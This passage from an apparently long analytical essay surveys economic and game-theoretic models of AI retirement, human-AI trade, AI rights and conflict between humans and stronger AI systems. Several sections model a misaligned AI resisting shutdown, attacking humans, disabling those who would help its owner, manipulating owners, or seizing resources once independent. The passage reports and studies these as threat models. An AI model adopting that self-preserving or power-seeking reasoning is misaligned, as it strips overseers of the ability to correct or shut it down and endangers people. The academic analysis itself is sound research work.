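Smith's argument is about keeping people in work, and it gives the opposite result for an old AI model. Suppose the old model could also provide an appointment worth $200, using one unit of computing. Running it would displace $2,000 of engineering, for a net loss of $1,800. The human doctor keeps the job because, unlike the old model, she does not use the scarce computing. The horse was in the same position as the old model, with urban land as the scarce resource. The rising opportunity cost that protects human workers also gives owners a stronger reason to retire old models, unless an old model has computing that nobody can use for anything else.

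### Customers who run out of money

Smith assumes that someone will pay for what AI produces. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, ask what happens to the buyers' money over many rounds of trade. They conclude that people might do best to buy nothing from a very capable AI.

An agent in their model can be a person, an AI system, a whole country, or a company together with all the AI systems it controls. In each round, every agent spends all its money, some on other agents' services and some on its own production. Money that it spends on itself stays with it. The spending matrix P records these choices: the entry P_ij is the share of agent j's money that goes to agent i, so each column adds up to 1. If x^t lists what every agent holds in round t, then the holdings in the next round are

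x^(t+1) = P x^t

The total amount of money and the spending shares stay fixed. If money can move from any agent to any other, directly or through others, average holdings settle into one fixed pattern, the stationary distribution x, which satisfies x = Px. An agent's long-run utility per round is the money it holds in that pattern multiplied by the utility it gets per dollar.

With two agents the pattern is easy to find. Agent 1 spends a share p of its money on agent 2, and agent 2 spends a share q on agent 1. Holdings stop changing when equal amounts flow each way, which happens when agent 1 has q/(p + q) of the money and agent 2 has the rest. If each dollar brings agent 1 utility a from its own production and b from agent 2, its long-run utility is

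V = [q/(p + q)] × [pb + (1 − p)a]

Buying more from agent 2 can raise the second factor, but it lowers the first, because agent 1 ends up with less money.

Zero trade is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing its own spending. If agent 2 never buys from agent 1, whatever agent 1 spends on agent 2 never comes back. If agent 1 keeps spending a fixed share this way, it eventually has nothing. Agent 1 therefore spends only on itself, and agent 2 does the same for the same reason, however good the other's services are.

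Trade is worthwhile only if buying at least doubles an agent's utility per dollar. In the most favorable case for agent 1, agent 2 spends everything on it. Agent 1 then ends up with all the money if it buys nothing, and with half if it spends everything on agent 2. Because buying halves its money, each dollar must yield at least twice the utility to make up the loss. If agent 1's utility per dollar is 1 from relying on itself (a) and 1.5 from buying (b), buying gives it a total utility of 0.75, compared with 1 from relying on itself. If b is 3, buying gives 1.5. Cai and colleagues prove that if buying fails to double utility per dollar for either agent, zero trade is the only equilibrium.

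Two agents can remain stuck without trade even when buying from each other would more than double their utility per dollar. Suppose it would triple it, and each agent starts with half the money. Without trade, each gets a utility of 0.5 per round. In a second equilibrium, each spends half its money buying from the other and gets 1. In a third, each spends all its money this way and gets 1.5. Neither agent can do better by leaving the zero-trade equilibrium on its own.

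The paper's title comes from a case with two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans. Any buyer gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either human, so the AI agents buy only from themselves, which gives them more utility and lets them keep the money. A human who kept buying from the AI agents would eventually run out of money. In every equilibrium, therefore, the AI agents sell nothing to the humans, despite being better at everything.

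This result is about whether people would buy from a powerful AI, which affects whether it is kept running because sales usually pay for upkeep. In the model, the AI agents manage without human customers because they have their own money and can meet their own needs. But an AI that belongs to a company has no money, and the company has to buy chips, power and labor from others. Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX is a large example of such spending. Some of what customers pay an AI company therefore goes to other people and firms. The theorem describes a possible future economy in which AI systems supply everything that AI systems need, and today's companies are far from that.

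In the model, a customer can even do best by buying from a weaker supplier. In one numerical example, agent 1 gets 9.8 units of utility per dollar from agent 2 and only 1 from agent 3. But agent 2 spends 1 percent of its money on agent 1, while agent 3 spends half. Agent 1 does best by buying only from agent 3, because it then holds about 27 percent of all the money instead of about 3 percent. Its utility per round is only slightly higher, at 0.274 compared with 0.271. A company with an inferior AI could similarly keep a customer by buying a lot from it.

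### Prices, patience and new money

The most important assumption is that utility per dollar stays the same even when one side has almost no money left. In a real economy, prices would change. Ricardo considered what would happen if England learned to make wine cheaply and stopped importing it from Portugal. Portugal would keep buying English cloth for a while, paying with money. As money moved to England, prices would rise there and fall in Portugal, until exporting the cloth was no longer profitable. Hume imagined four-fifths of Britain's money vanishing overnight, and expected the price of labor and goods to fall. If people spent most of their money on AI services, their own work would become cheaper too. The AI agents might then find it worth buying, and some of the money would return to people.

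The fixed stock of money is also unrealistic, and Cai and colleagues leave the case of a growing supply to future work. A government could redistribute the existing money by taxing the AI agents in every round and paying the proceeds to people. A person could then buy from the AI agents without ending up penniless, so the main reason for refusing to buy would be much weaker.

An agent with fixed spending shares cannot buy something once and then stop. An agent that cares only about the long run also gives no weight to a single purchase, even an extremely useful one. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the first paper, changes both assumptions. Its agents can vary their purchases with their wealth and over time. They also discount the future, so a benefit one round from now is worth γ times the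 same benefit today, where γ is less than 1.

The paper's trading example has two humans, one AI and a single unit of wealth. The first human gets a benefit of 100 by giving the unit to the AI or 5 by giving it to the second human. The second human gets 80 by giving it to the AI or 100 by giving it to the first human. The AI gets 1,000 per round by spending the unit on itself and only 30 by spending it on a human, so it never gives the unit back.

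If the first human buys from the AI, they get a benefit of 100 once and nothing afterward. If the humans buy only from each other, the unit returns to the first human every second round, and the repeated benefits of 5 are worth 5/(1 − γ²) in total. This total exceeds 100 only if γ is above about 0.975. When γ is 0.9, it is about 26, so the first human buys from the AI and then has no money. Under the new assumptions, buyers compare one large benefit now with many small ones later instead of applying the doubling rule, and only very patient buyers refuse the AI's services.

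The humans must be more patient to refuse the AI when money circulates slowly. If a round lasts a month, the first human would refuse even while discounting the future by 26 percent a year. If a round lasts a year, the limit is about 2.5 percent. Refusal is also harder in a larger group. Suppose a hundred people buy from one another in a circle, with the same benefit of 5 per purchase. The money takes a hundred rounds to return, and γ has to be above about 0.9995 for someone to refuse. So in a large economy, most individual customers would probably buy from the AI, even if the group would be richer in the long run by keeping its money. Stopping them would take something like a law or a collective boycott.

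Yang and colleagues still assume a fixed amount of wealth and fixed prices. If prices could change in their example, a human would have to cut their price to 3 percent of the original or less before the AI gained as much from buying their work as from spending on itself. Lower prices could therefore revive trade without giving the seller enough to live on. Similarly, an old model that sold its work to the owners of much better ones might not earn enough to cover its electricity.

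In the trading example, an agent without money also cannot produce anything for itself. This assumption is too pessimistic about people, who can grow food or repair a roof without money. It is more realistic for an AI agent that pays for its own computing, as Ball predicts some will, because such an agent would stop working when its money ran out unless someone else paid.

The paper also gives a reason to keep workers who add nothing now. A firm's senior workers produce 30 per period with the help of AI. Junior workers cost the firm 3 per period and add no output while the seniors use AI. The firm still does best to hire juniors because it accounts for a 7 percent chance each period that the seniors will leave, and it cannot hire trained replacements. This reason is weaker for an AI model, because its owner can store the weights and restart it when needed. An AI agent that learns from its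 daily work is more like a junior employee, since switching it off also stops its training.

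## When the valuable system is also a rival

An owner choosing between an old model and a cheaper one can assume that either will stop when told to. A more capable AI might have goals that shutdown would defeat, and some ability to prevent the shutdown. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein model what such an AI and the people around it would do if each side pursued only its own goals. The article is mainly about keeping AI systems from attacking people. But Salib and Goldstein count switching an AI off as one way for people to attack it, so their results also apply directly to whether people would keep a powerful AI running.

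### Which AI systems the model covers

The AI in the model has goals that conflict with people's. It doesn't have to be conscious or hostile. Developers give an AI its goals indirectly, by rewarding it during training, and it may learn goals they didn't intend. In one well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game was rewarded for hitting balloons along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting them and never finished the race.

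The AI can also reason strategically, meaning it predicts what others will do and plans accordingly. An AI without this ability would not foresee its own shutdown, so it would not prepare for it.

Finally, it has moderate power, meaning that it might escape or defeat human control but could also lose. Salib and Goldstein put today's systems in a low-power group that people can reliably control, such as GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from people.

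The model therefore hardly applies to the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5, because conflict matters only when the AI might win. Opus 4.5's owner can simply stop serving it, so the decision depends on running costs and substitutes.

### Why usefulness can hasten replacement

A company wants all the value its AI can produce. The AI has no free time and no money of its own, so any computing it uses for its own goals is a loss to the company. Salib and Goldstein point out that the loss grows with the value of the AI's work.

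Suppose an AI does work worth $1,000 an hour but spends a tenth of its time on a project of its own. That costs the owner $100 an hour. If a replacement would do the same work without the side project, and switching would cost $500,000, the switch pays for itself in 5,000 hours. For an AI whose work is worth $10,000 an hour, the switch pays for itself in 500 hours. The more valuable AI gives its owner a stronger reason to replace it, as long as an equally capable replacement exists.

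A misaligned AI could also do worse than waste time. It might offer itself to its owner's competitor in return for some freedom, or talk its owner into projects that serve the AI's own goals.

An AI that reasons strategically would expect its owner to replace it. It would also expect courts, police and governments to take the owner's side, so it would have reason to disable anyone who might help the owner. Salib and Goldstein note that the company that owns an AI gets the benefits of shutting it down, while everyone else bears much of the risk of retaliation.

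### Peace is worth more, and both sides attack

The model has two players, humans and AIs, and each chooses between attacking the other and ignoring it. Humans attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each side tries to make its attack permanent, because an opponent that recovers could strike back. A side that ignores the other pursues its own goals instead.

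| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 2,000 in total, although peace would have given them 6,000.

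Salib and Goldstein's argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. They assume that a successful attacker gains resources the other side would have used, that fighting destroys some of what both sides want, that striking first is better than defending, and that the most destructive outcome is a war in which both sides attack.

Raising the value of peace helps only if peace becomes worth more than a one-sided attack. If peace were worth 4,900 to each side, they would have 9,800 together, nearly five times what they get from war. But each would still get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful opponent, so both would attack. An AI can therefore be part of a very productive arrangement and still be switched off.

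Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help either. It already expects people to delete it if they can, so the threat of a fine or criminal penalty wouldn't deter it any further.

### A right not to be deleted

A legislature could forbid companies from deleting an AI or changing its goals without good reason. In Salib and Goldstein's model of such a law, owners are still allowed to make the AI work for them almost continuously. Under this law, humans choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying.

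| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI obeys** | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

The important change is in the bottom-left cell, where the law moves 1,500 from humans to the AI. Without the law, humans would get 5,000 there and the AI nothing. If humans exploit the AI, it now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking. If the AI obeys, humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by ignoring it. Neither side gains by changing only its own choice, so there is no war.

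The transfer has to be more than 1,000, or the AI would rather fight. It also has to be less than 2,000, or humans would rather leave the AI alone, and then the AI would attack. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the transfer would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible. So whether the law keeps the peace depends on the value of a one-sided attack, which nobody could measure in advance.

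Even when the law prevents an AI from being deleted, it doesn't ensure that the AI runs much. Salib and Goldstein describe a company that can't legally delete a misaligned model, but keeps its weights while hardly running it and gives nearly all its computers to a better-aligned successor.

The AI also has reason to doubt that the law will last. Everything the AI gains from the law comes at humans' expense, so humans will be tempted to repeal it. If the AI expects repeal, it expects to return to the original game, in which it should attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for rights that humans would benefit from respecting.

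### How contracts are meant to change the choice

Ordinary trade has a similar problem on a small scale. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 3 if the seller delivers and the buyer pays, and 1 if neither does anything. If one side cheats, by taking the goods without paying or the money without delivering, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Without courts, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so they don't trade. If the victim can sue, the cheat ends up with 2 instead of 5, and both do best by keeping the bargain.

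Humans and an AI could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of such a conflict would leave no court able to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose many small contracts instead. An AI needs computing power for its own goals, and people own the computers, so it might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court could enforce a bargain of that size.

The AI would also need the right to own property, since otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned. It would need the right to sue people who damage it, since otherwise they could force it into deals by threatening damage. Corporations already have roughly these rights. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, because each could let an AI gain strength quickly or in secret.

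Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein reduce the whole game to this table:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

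Once the AI has the right to trade, a side that expects the other to trade does best by trading too. Unlike the right not to be deleted, the right to trade makes both sides richer, which gives humans a reason not to repeal it. Humans could still tax the AI until its property was worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments rarely do this to foreign companies or to immigrants who cannot vote, because it would destroy the benefits of dealing with them.

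They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. All of this evidence comes from groups of people, so it may not apply to an AI that people could shut down and replace.

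### What repeated trade requires

The figure of 1,667 rounds counts a benefit in the distant future as equal to one today. If the traders discount the future, more rounds can make up for it only when the discount is small, though Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. In Yang and colleagues' model, benefits are multiplied by γ for each round of delay. Endless trade is then worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only when γ is above 0.9994. Both sides could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer trade if they traded every day, but only by about 0.7 percent if they traded every month, and few companies discount the future that little.

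Trade must also have no known end, as Salib and Goldstein accept. In a final round, attacking would bring 5,000 and trading only 3, so both sides would attack. Each would foresee this and attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In their appendix, the two sides do cooperate in a game of exactly three rounds, but only because an attacker forfeits its earlier earnings. Each trade in that version is worth 4, so a side has earned 8 after two rounds. Trading again would bring its total to 12, while a successful attack would leave it with 10. If it could keep the 8, attacking would give it 18.

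If a company announces that a model will go offline on January 22, everyone knows when the last round of cooperation is. This is harmless for Opus 4.5, but giving the same notice to a moderately powerful, misaligned AI would remove its main reason to cooperate. Its owner might have to offer it something after that date, such as a smaller supply of computing power.

Even when trade has no end, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and compare the game to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each will settle for a hare if it doubts the other. How much trust they need depends on what trade is worth:

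| Value of trade to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

So at 1,667 rounds, almost any doubt would lead to war. Twice as many rounds would make trade the better choice even if an attack were more likely than not. To build trust, Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. Humans could take everything the systems produced at that stage, so giving up some of it would be a convincing sign that humans meant to cooperate.

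The model also leaves out the possibility of replacing the AI. After a successful attack, humans get 5,000 and trade stops forever. But if they could switch the AI off and trade with another one, they would get the 5,000 as well as 3 in every later round, and no number of rounds would make it better to keep the first AI. Salib and Goldstein's own example of an owner who prefers a better-aligned successor involves such a replacement. So the gains from trade protect a particular AI only if people would lose those gains by switching it off. The gains also have to be large enough, and comparative advantage alone doesn't ensure that when both sides need the same scarce resource.

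### Stopping a system before it grows stronger

In the models above, neither side's strength changes. But AI systems have been improving quickly, and the prospect of a much stronger AI gives people a separate reason to stop a valuable one.

The reasoning comes from the study of war. The online post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarizes the puzzle in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want, so both should prefer to divide them peacefully, roughly according to their strength. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

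Fearon argued that rational states fight mainly because they conceal how strong they are or because they can't rely on each other to keep an agreement. Robert Powell later focused on the second cause, called the commitment problem, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Humans could have reason to attack a valuable AI if they expect it to grow stronger. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner. Today humans would have a 90 percent chance of winning, so they can expect 72 units from a war and the AI can expect 8. In a few years the chances will be even, and each side could expect 40. The AI will then refuse any settlement that gives it less than 40, so if humans wait, they will get at most 60, which is less than the 72 they can expect from attacking now.

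Both sides would prefer a permanent division that gave humans 80 and the AI 20. The AI could sincerely promise this today, but in a few years it could get 40 by fighting, and nothing would hold it to the promise. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) likewise concludes that war becomes more likely when nobody can enforce a peace treaty, because either side may later take advantage of it.

Humans who wait lose 32 of what they could win by force, more than the 20 that war would destroy. They would still wait if the AI's work in the meantime were worth more than the difference of 12. An AI's value can therefore delay an attack on it, but a more useful AI may also gain strength faster.

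Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this trap because it benefits both sides. The example suggests that trade does so only if the benefits make up for what humans lose by waiting. An owner also has more reason to act early than most states do, because an owner who switches off an AI while it is still weak loses little and runs hardly any risk of retaliation.

Slower growth would make a peaceful settlement possible again. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 70 percent, they could expect 56 from a later war, and their loss of 16 would be less than the 20 that war destroys. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), therefore proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities and measuring those capabilities better. A cap would make an AI less useful in the long run, but its owner might be more willing to keep it.

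An AI might also be able to make promises that states can't. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft post that builds on Salib and Goldstein's model, suggests that an AI could rewrite its own code so that it would not harm people, and prove it had done so. People would have to be able to check the proof, and that may be a long way off because it is difficult to understand how AI systems work. Goldstein lists this difficulty among the likely causes of war.

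### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case. They accept that other games are possible. "From Conflict to Coexistence" tries several, and replaces humanity as a whole with whoever actually controls the AI. In one version the player is the company, or lab, that built it:

| Outcome | AI still depends on the lab | AI can survive alone |
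|---|---|---|
| Both attack | AI 200, lab 500 | 800 each |
| Only the AI attacks | AI 1,500, lab 0 | AI 5,000, lab 0 |
| Only the lab attacks | AI 0, lab 2,000 | AI 0, lab 2,000 |
| Neither attacks | 4,000 each | 4,000 each |

While the AI needs the lab's computers and engineers, it gets more from peace than from a one-sided attack, so peace is possible if the two trust each other. Once the AI can survive alone, attacking is always better for it. The lab would still prefer peace, but it knows the AI will attack, so it attacks too and gets 800 instead of nothing.

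A national government and an AI that helps run its economy and defense are again in a stag hunt, because the AI still needs people to maintain its power supply and hardware. Each side does best to cooperate as long as it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below about 77 or 78 percent, so peace in this version can survive a great deal of suspicion. The post calculates that in one equilibrium each side attacks about 78 percent of the time and takes this as a strong bias toward conflict, but the figure is better understood as the break-even point between cooperating and attacking.

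These payoffs are as invented as Salib and Goldstein's, and different numbers could produce either game. But the comparison shows how much the result depends on whether the AI could manage without the people who run it. An owner can more safely keep an AI that would stop working within days if its engineers left. Agents that earn their own money and rent their own computers, like those Ball predicts, would be moving toward the right-hand column.

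### Would anyone build an AI that keeps its own earnings?

Salib and Goldstein's proposal would take income away from the companies that pay to develop AI. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to train and will earn $1.5 billion after running costs. A company that keeps all the earnings makes a profit of $500 million. If the AI keeps half, the company receives only $750 million and loses $250 million overall, so it would not build the system. The company would need at least two-thirds of the earnings to break even.

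The cost of these rights to a company would depend on how misaligned its AI was. An AI that wanted what its owner wanted could hold property and still hand over its earnings, so a company confident in its training methods would expect to lose little. The rights would be expensive for a company that expected its AI to use the money for other goals. That might discourage companies from building the most dangerous systems, which many people would count as a benefit. Salib and Goldstein say that banning such systems until alignment improves might be wise if it were feasible. Their proposal is for a world in which misaligned systems appear anyway, intentionally or not.

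They don't expect companies to give their obsolete, less-aligned systems bank accounts voluntarily, so legislators would have to require it. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an online essay that supports similar rights, concedes that granting these rights in response to signs of misalignment looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

A right to own property would not guarantee an income either. An older AI that earned less than its upkeep cost would stop running even though nobody had attacked it.

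### Would rights strengthen a dangerous AI?

An AI with money could buy computers, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein take this worry seriously but argue that it applies only in a narrow case. A very powerful AI could defeat humanity with or without rights, and a weak one could not do so even with extra money. The danger comes from a moderately powerful AI that uses its earnings to become so strong that it no longer fears people or needs to trade with them.

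They reply that without rights, humans and such an AI would fight almost at once, so at worst rights delay the conflict. But the later conflict could be much worse for people because the AI would be stronger. The reply also assumes that the game without rights is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is already a stag hunt, as in some versions in "From Conflict to Coexistence", the two sides might have lived in peace anyway. In that case, granting rights could leave people with an AI they can no longer manage.

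Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI from improving itself without human oversight or investing in weapons or political influence. It could require the AI to record how it uses computing power and to give regulators copies of its weights. An AI with property has something to lose, so fines and trading bans could deter it. Penalties would have to be much larger than the immediate harm, since an AI that secretly gained power might not have hurt anyone yet.

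Even an unreliable off switch could make attacking less attractive to the AI. If the switch had a 40 percent chance of defeating an attack and leaving the AI with nothing, the AI's expected gain from attacking would fall from 5,000 to 3,000. Just over 1,000 rounds of trade, instead of 1,667, would then be worth more to the AI than attacking. The switch would not reduce the humans' temptation to attack, so the AI would still have to trust them.

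### Responsibility and the off switch

Pope Leo XIV objected to AI rights for a different reason. On October 30, 2026, he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. If an AI could own property and be sued, a company might tell the victims of an accident to sue the AI, which might have very little money.

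Salib and Goldstein answer that laws designed to hold people accountable will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight, and that someone has to be able to penalize the AI itself. They also welcome new laws against people who misuse AI, and their proposal does not require courts to excuse the company that built a harmful system. But a legislature that granted the rights without settling the company's liability would create the confusion that the Pope described.

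Others fear that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, attribute this concern to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark. They first reply that corporations differ from human beings in law because a state creates corporations and can dissolve them. An AI with only corporate rights would therefore pose no new legal obstacle to shutdown. The state's power to dissolve it makes Salib and Goldstein's proposal safer for people, but the AI would have to rely on the state's interest in continued trade.

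Alexander and Simon don't think that current AI systems qualify for the fundamental rights that humans have and no state can revoke, and they don't recommend building any that would. They argue that even if such systems did appear, US law could still require an off switch that saved an AI's weights and current state. They compare this to quarantine or pretrial detention, which restrict a person's liberty to protect others and remain subject to review. Permanently deleting an AI would be much harder to justify.

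Alexander and Simon also think that an AI with legal protection might be more willing to let people switch it off. That is plausible if the AI expects to return, because it loses much less from a temporary pause than from deletion. But the promise to restart it has the same weakness as other promises between unequal parties, because once the AI is off, it can't do anything if people decide to leave it in storage.

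## Whether stronger AI systems would keep a weaker partner

So far, people have decided whether AI systems keep running. In the agent markets that Tomašev and his co-authors propose, AI systems would decide which other AI systems get work, and some would be much more capable than the systems they choose among. In the closest formal models, humanity is the weaker party, and the question is whether a very powerful AI would keep dealing with people. The results therefore apply to a weaker AI only where it resembles humanity in the relevant way.

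A stronger AI would often have less reason to keep a weaker AI running than to keep humanity. It could run copies of itself on the weaker AI's chips immediately, but it would have to build something on people's land before it could use that land and energy. Anyone with the weaker AI's weights can make more copies, so no single copy is scarce. Storing the weights costs little, so switching the system off gives up little that might be useful later. In both cases, though, the stronger side weighs what it gets from its partner against what it could do with the partner's resources.

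### What might hold a stronger AI back

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson looks for reasons it might not take everything, and weakens humanity's position step by step.

At first people can still punish theft. Punishment is expensive, so the AI will believe the threat of it only if letting the theft go would cost people more. If a theft costs people $10 million, and recovering the zinc and punishing the AI costs $6 million, they will do it, so the AI buys its zinc instead of stealing it. If punishment costs $15 million, they will put up with the theft. The threat also fails against an AI strong enough to evade punishment. A weaker AI can't sue anyone, but its owner can, and for now that is probably its best protection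 against other AI systems.

Thompson then supposes that nobody can punish the AI, but that equally strong AIs rule other areas and people can move. With invented numbers, the local AI could take 100 at once and then 20 a year from whoever remained, or it could take 60 every year and give people no reason to leave. It does better to hold back if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is the 100, s is the 20, T is the 60, and δ is what a unit next year is worth today. Here δ has to be at least 0.5. If few people could leave, and the AI could still take 50 a year afterward, δ would have to be at least 0.8. Competition gives no protection if the rulers collude, if no rival would take less, or if the local AI is too impatient.

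A ruler whose subjects can emigrate has a reason to treat them with restraint, because their labor leaves with them. A weaker AI could flee by sending its weights to a rival's computers, but it would leave a copy behind. A stronger AI that held this copy would lose none of the weaker AI's work, so the threat of flight would give it no reason for restraint.

Even if there is only one ruler and people cannot leave, they can still produce less when they expect to lose everything. The same inequality applies, and a patient AI taxes people instead of robbing them. It might even commit to limiting its share, since people produce more when they can keep some of what they produce. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that doing so increased what it could extract.

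Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that can invest what it takes also has a reason to take it early. In the example, it would do better to seize everything at once if it could more than double its resources each year.

A more serious problem is that Thompson assumes the AI would get less after seizing everything than it would from taxes. If its own machines could earn 80 a year on the seized land, it would get 100 at once and then 80 a year, instead of 60 a year in taxes, so it would seize everything however patient it was. Thompson also argues that the AI would rather leave zinc to people because its own computing has better uses, but this argument from comparative advantage fails when both sides need the same resources.

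In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, and people can respond by producing just enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 to the AI on delivery, but the AI could get 40 now by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance if one unit of value on delivery is worth at least 0.8 units to it today. A less patient AI will ignore people and leave them poor.

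Thompson considers this situation worse for people than a permanent ruler. But in the model's payoffs, people who sell on credit get the full benefit of trade, while a patient ruler taxes them forever.

Refusing to work is a weak threat for an AI, because whoever controls its weights can retrain it or restart an earlier copy that hasn't refused.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires punishment, escape and patience to fail together. That is true if the AI needs people to produce what it wants, but patience no longer protects people if the AI can replace them.

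### How much the weaker side needs

The model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) centers on the possibility that an AI could do without people. Humans get a share x of a stock of resources, and the AI gets the rest. The AI produces κ, its capability, from each unit of resources as long as humans get enough to keep working. Otherwise, its output per unit falls to a fraction θ of κ. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. When θ is 0, the AI can produce nothing without people, and when θ is 1, it doesn't need them.

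If the AI keeps its partner it produces κ(1 − x), and if it takes everything it produces κθ. An AI that doesn't care about people therefore gains from keeping them only if

θ < 1 − x

For the relationship to benefit people too, x has to be large enough both to keep them working and to make them better off than they were before AI.

At an independence of 0.9, an AI whose output could reach 100 produces 90 alone. A partner that needs 5 percent of the resources leaves it with 95, so exchange can sustain that partner. A partner that needs 15 percent leaves it with 85, less than it produces alone. Greater capability by itself doesn't change either result, since an AI a thousand times as capable would produce 90,000 alone and have 95,000 or 85,000 with the partner. A more capable AI is dangerous to its partner here because Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability.

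The condition also gives the right answer for an old AI model. In the two-server example, the new model could make 48 code fixes an hour if something else wrote the summaries, and 28 if it had to write them too, so its independence is 28/48, or about 0.58. The old model needs one of the two servers, a share of 0.5. Since 0.58 is more than 1 − 0.5, the old model isn't worth keeping. This matches the direct count of 28 fixes an hour without it and 24 with it. If the old model were small enough to write the summaries on a quarter of a server, its share would be only 0.125 and it would be worth keeping.

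Even a partner worth keeping may do badly. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. For people, this may be worse than life before AI, because they could lose land, energy and materials to the AI if talks fail. Suppose people need 5 percent of resources to keep working and 15 percent to live as well as before. An AI with an independence of 0.5 could easily spare the 15 percent. But it would give them only 5 percent if it had nearly all the bargaining power and people would be worse off than that without a deal.

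Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62 percent of them, some division of resources would have benefited both sides without any goodwill from the AI, but both sides benefited in only 37 percent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges of assumptions Mohseni chose, so they aren't forecasts. The shortfall matters less for an AI's survival than for human welfare, because an AI that receives only its upkeep can still run.

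A weaker partner can also protect itself if it can do damage. If it could destroy a tenth of the AI's potential output, the largest share it could hold at an independence of 0.9 would rise from 10 to 20 percent, enough for the partner that needs 15 percent. But the AI would then have a good reason to disarm its partner, and if the AI's output grew tenfold while the possible damage stayed the same, the limit would fall to 11 percent.

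### Replaceable suppliers

A stronger AI may need a certain kind of work without needing any particular worker. Mohseni proves that when several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would have without a deal, however much the AI depends on the supply. The groups undercut one another, like the owners of surplus gloves in Shapley's example. If the supply is worth 1,000 to the AI and each of two groups would have 10 without a deal, the price falls to 10.

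The groups could avoid this by bargaining together. A group that alone controls something the AI needs is also in a strong position. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 percent of the population controls the AI's computing supply. Even without any goodwill from the AI, that group stays better off than before AI until independence passes 0.92. Everyone else already needs a great deal of goodwill to stay better off when independence is 0.5, partly because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

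Copies of an AI model are more alike than any two groups of people. If several companies host the same published weights, a stronger AI can buy the model's work from whichever company charges least, and competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running the model. The model stays in use somewhere, but any particular company or copy can be replaced.

Mohseni shows that rival AIs bidding for the same weaker partner can raise its share to at most 1 − θ, which is 10 percent when independence (θ) is 0.9. The competition between rulers that Thompson describes would therefore protect people less as the rulers came to need them less.

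### Freezing a partner at its present strength

In the previous section, people had a reason to attack an AI before it grew stronger. Mohseni considers a milder step, in which people stop the AI from becoming more capable and carry on under the present agreement. The current system would then stay in service instead of being replaced by a more capable successor.

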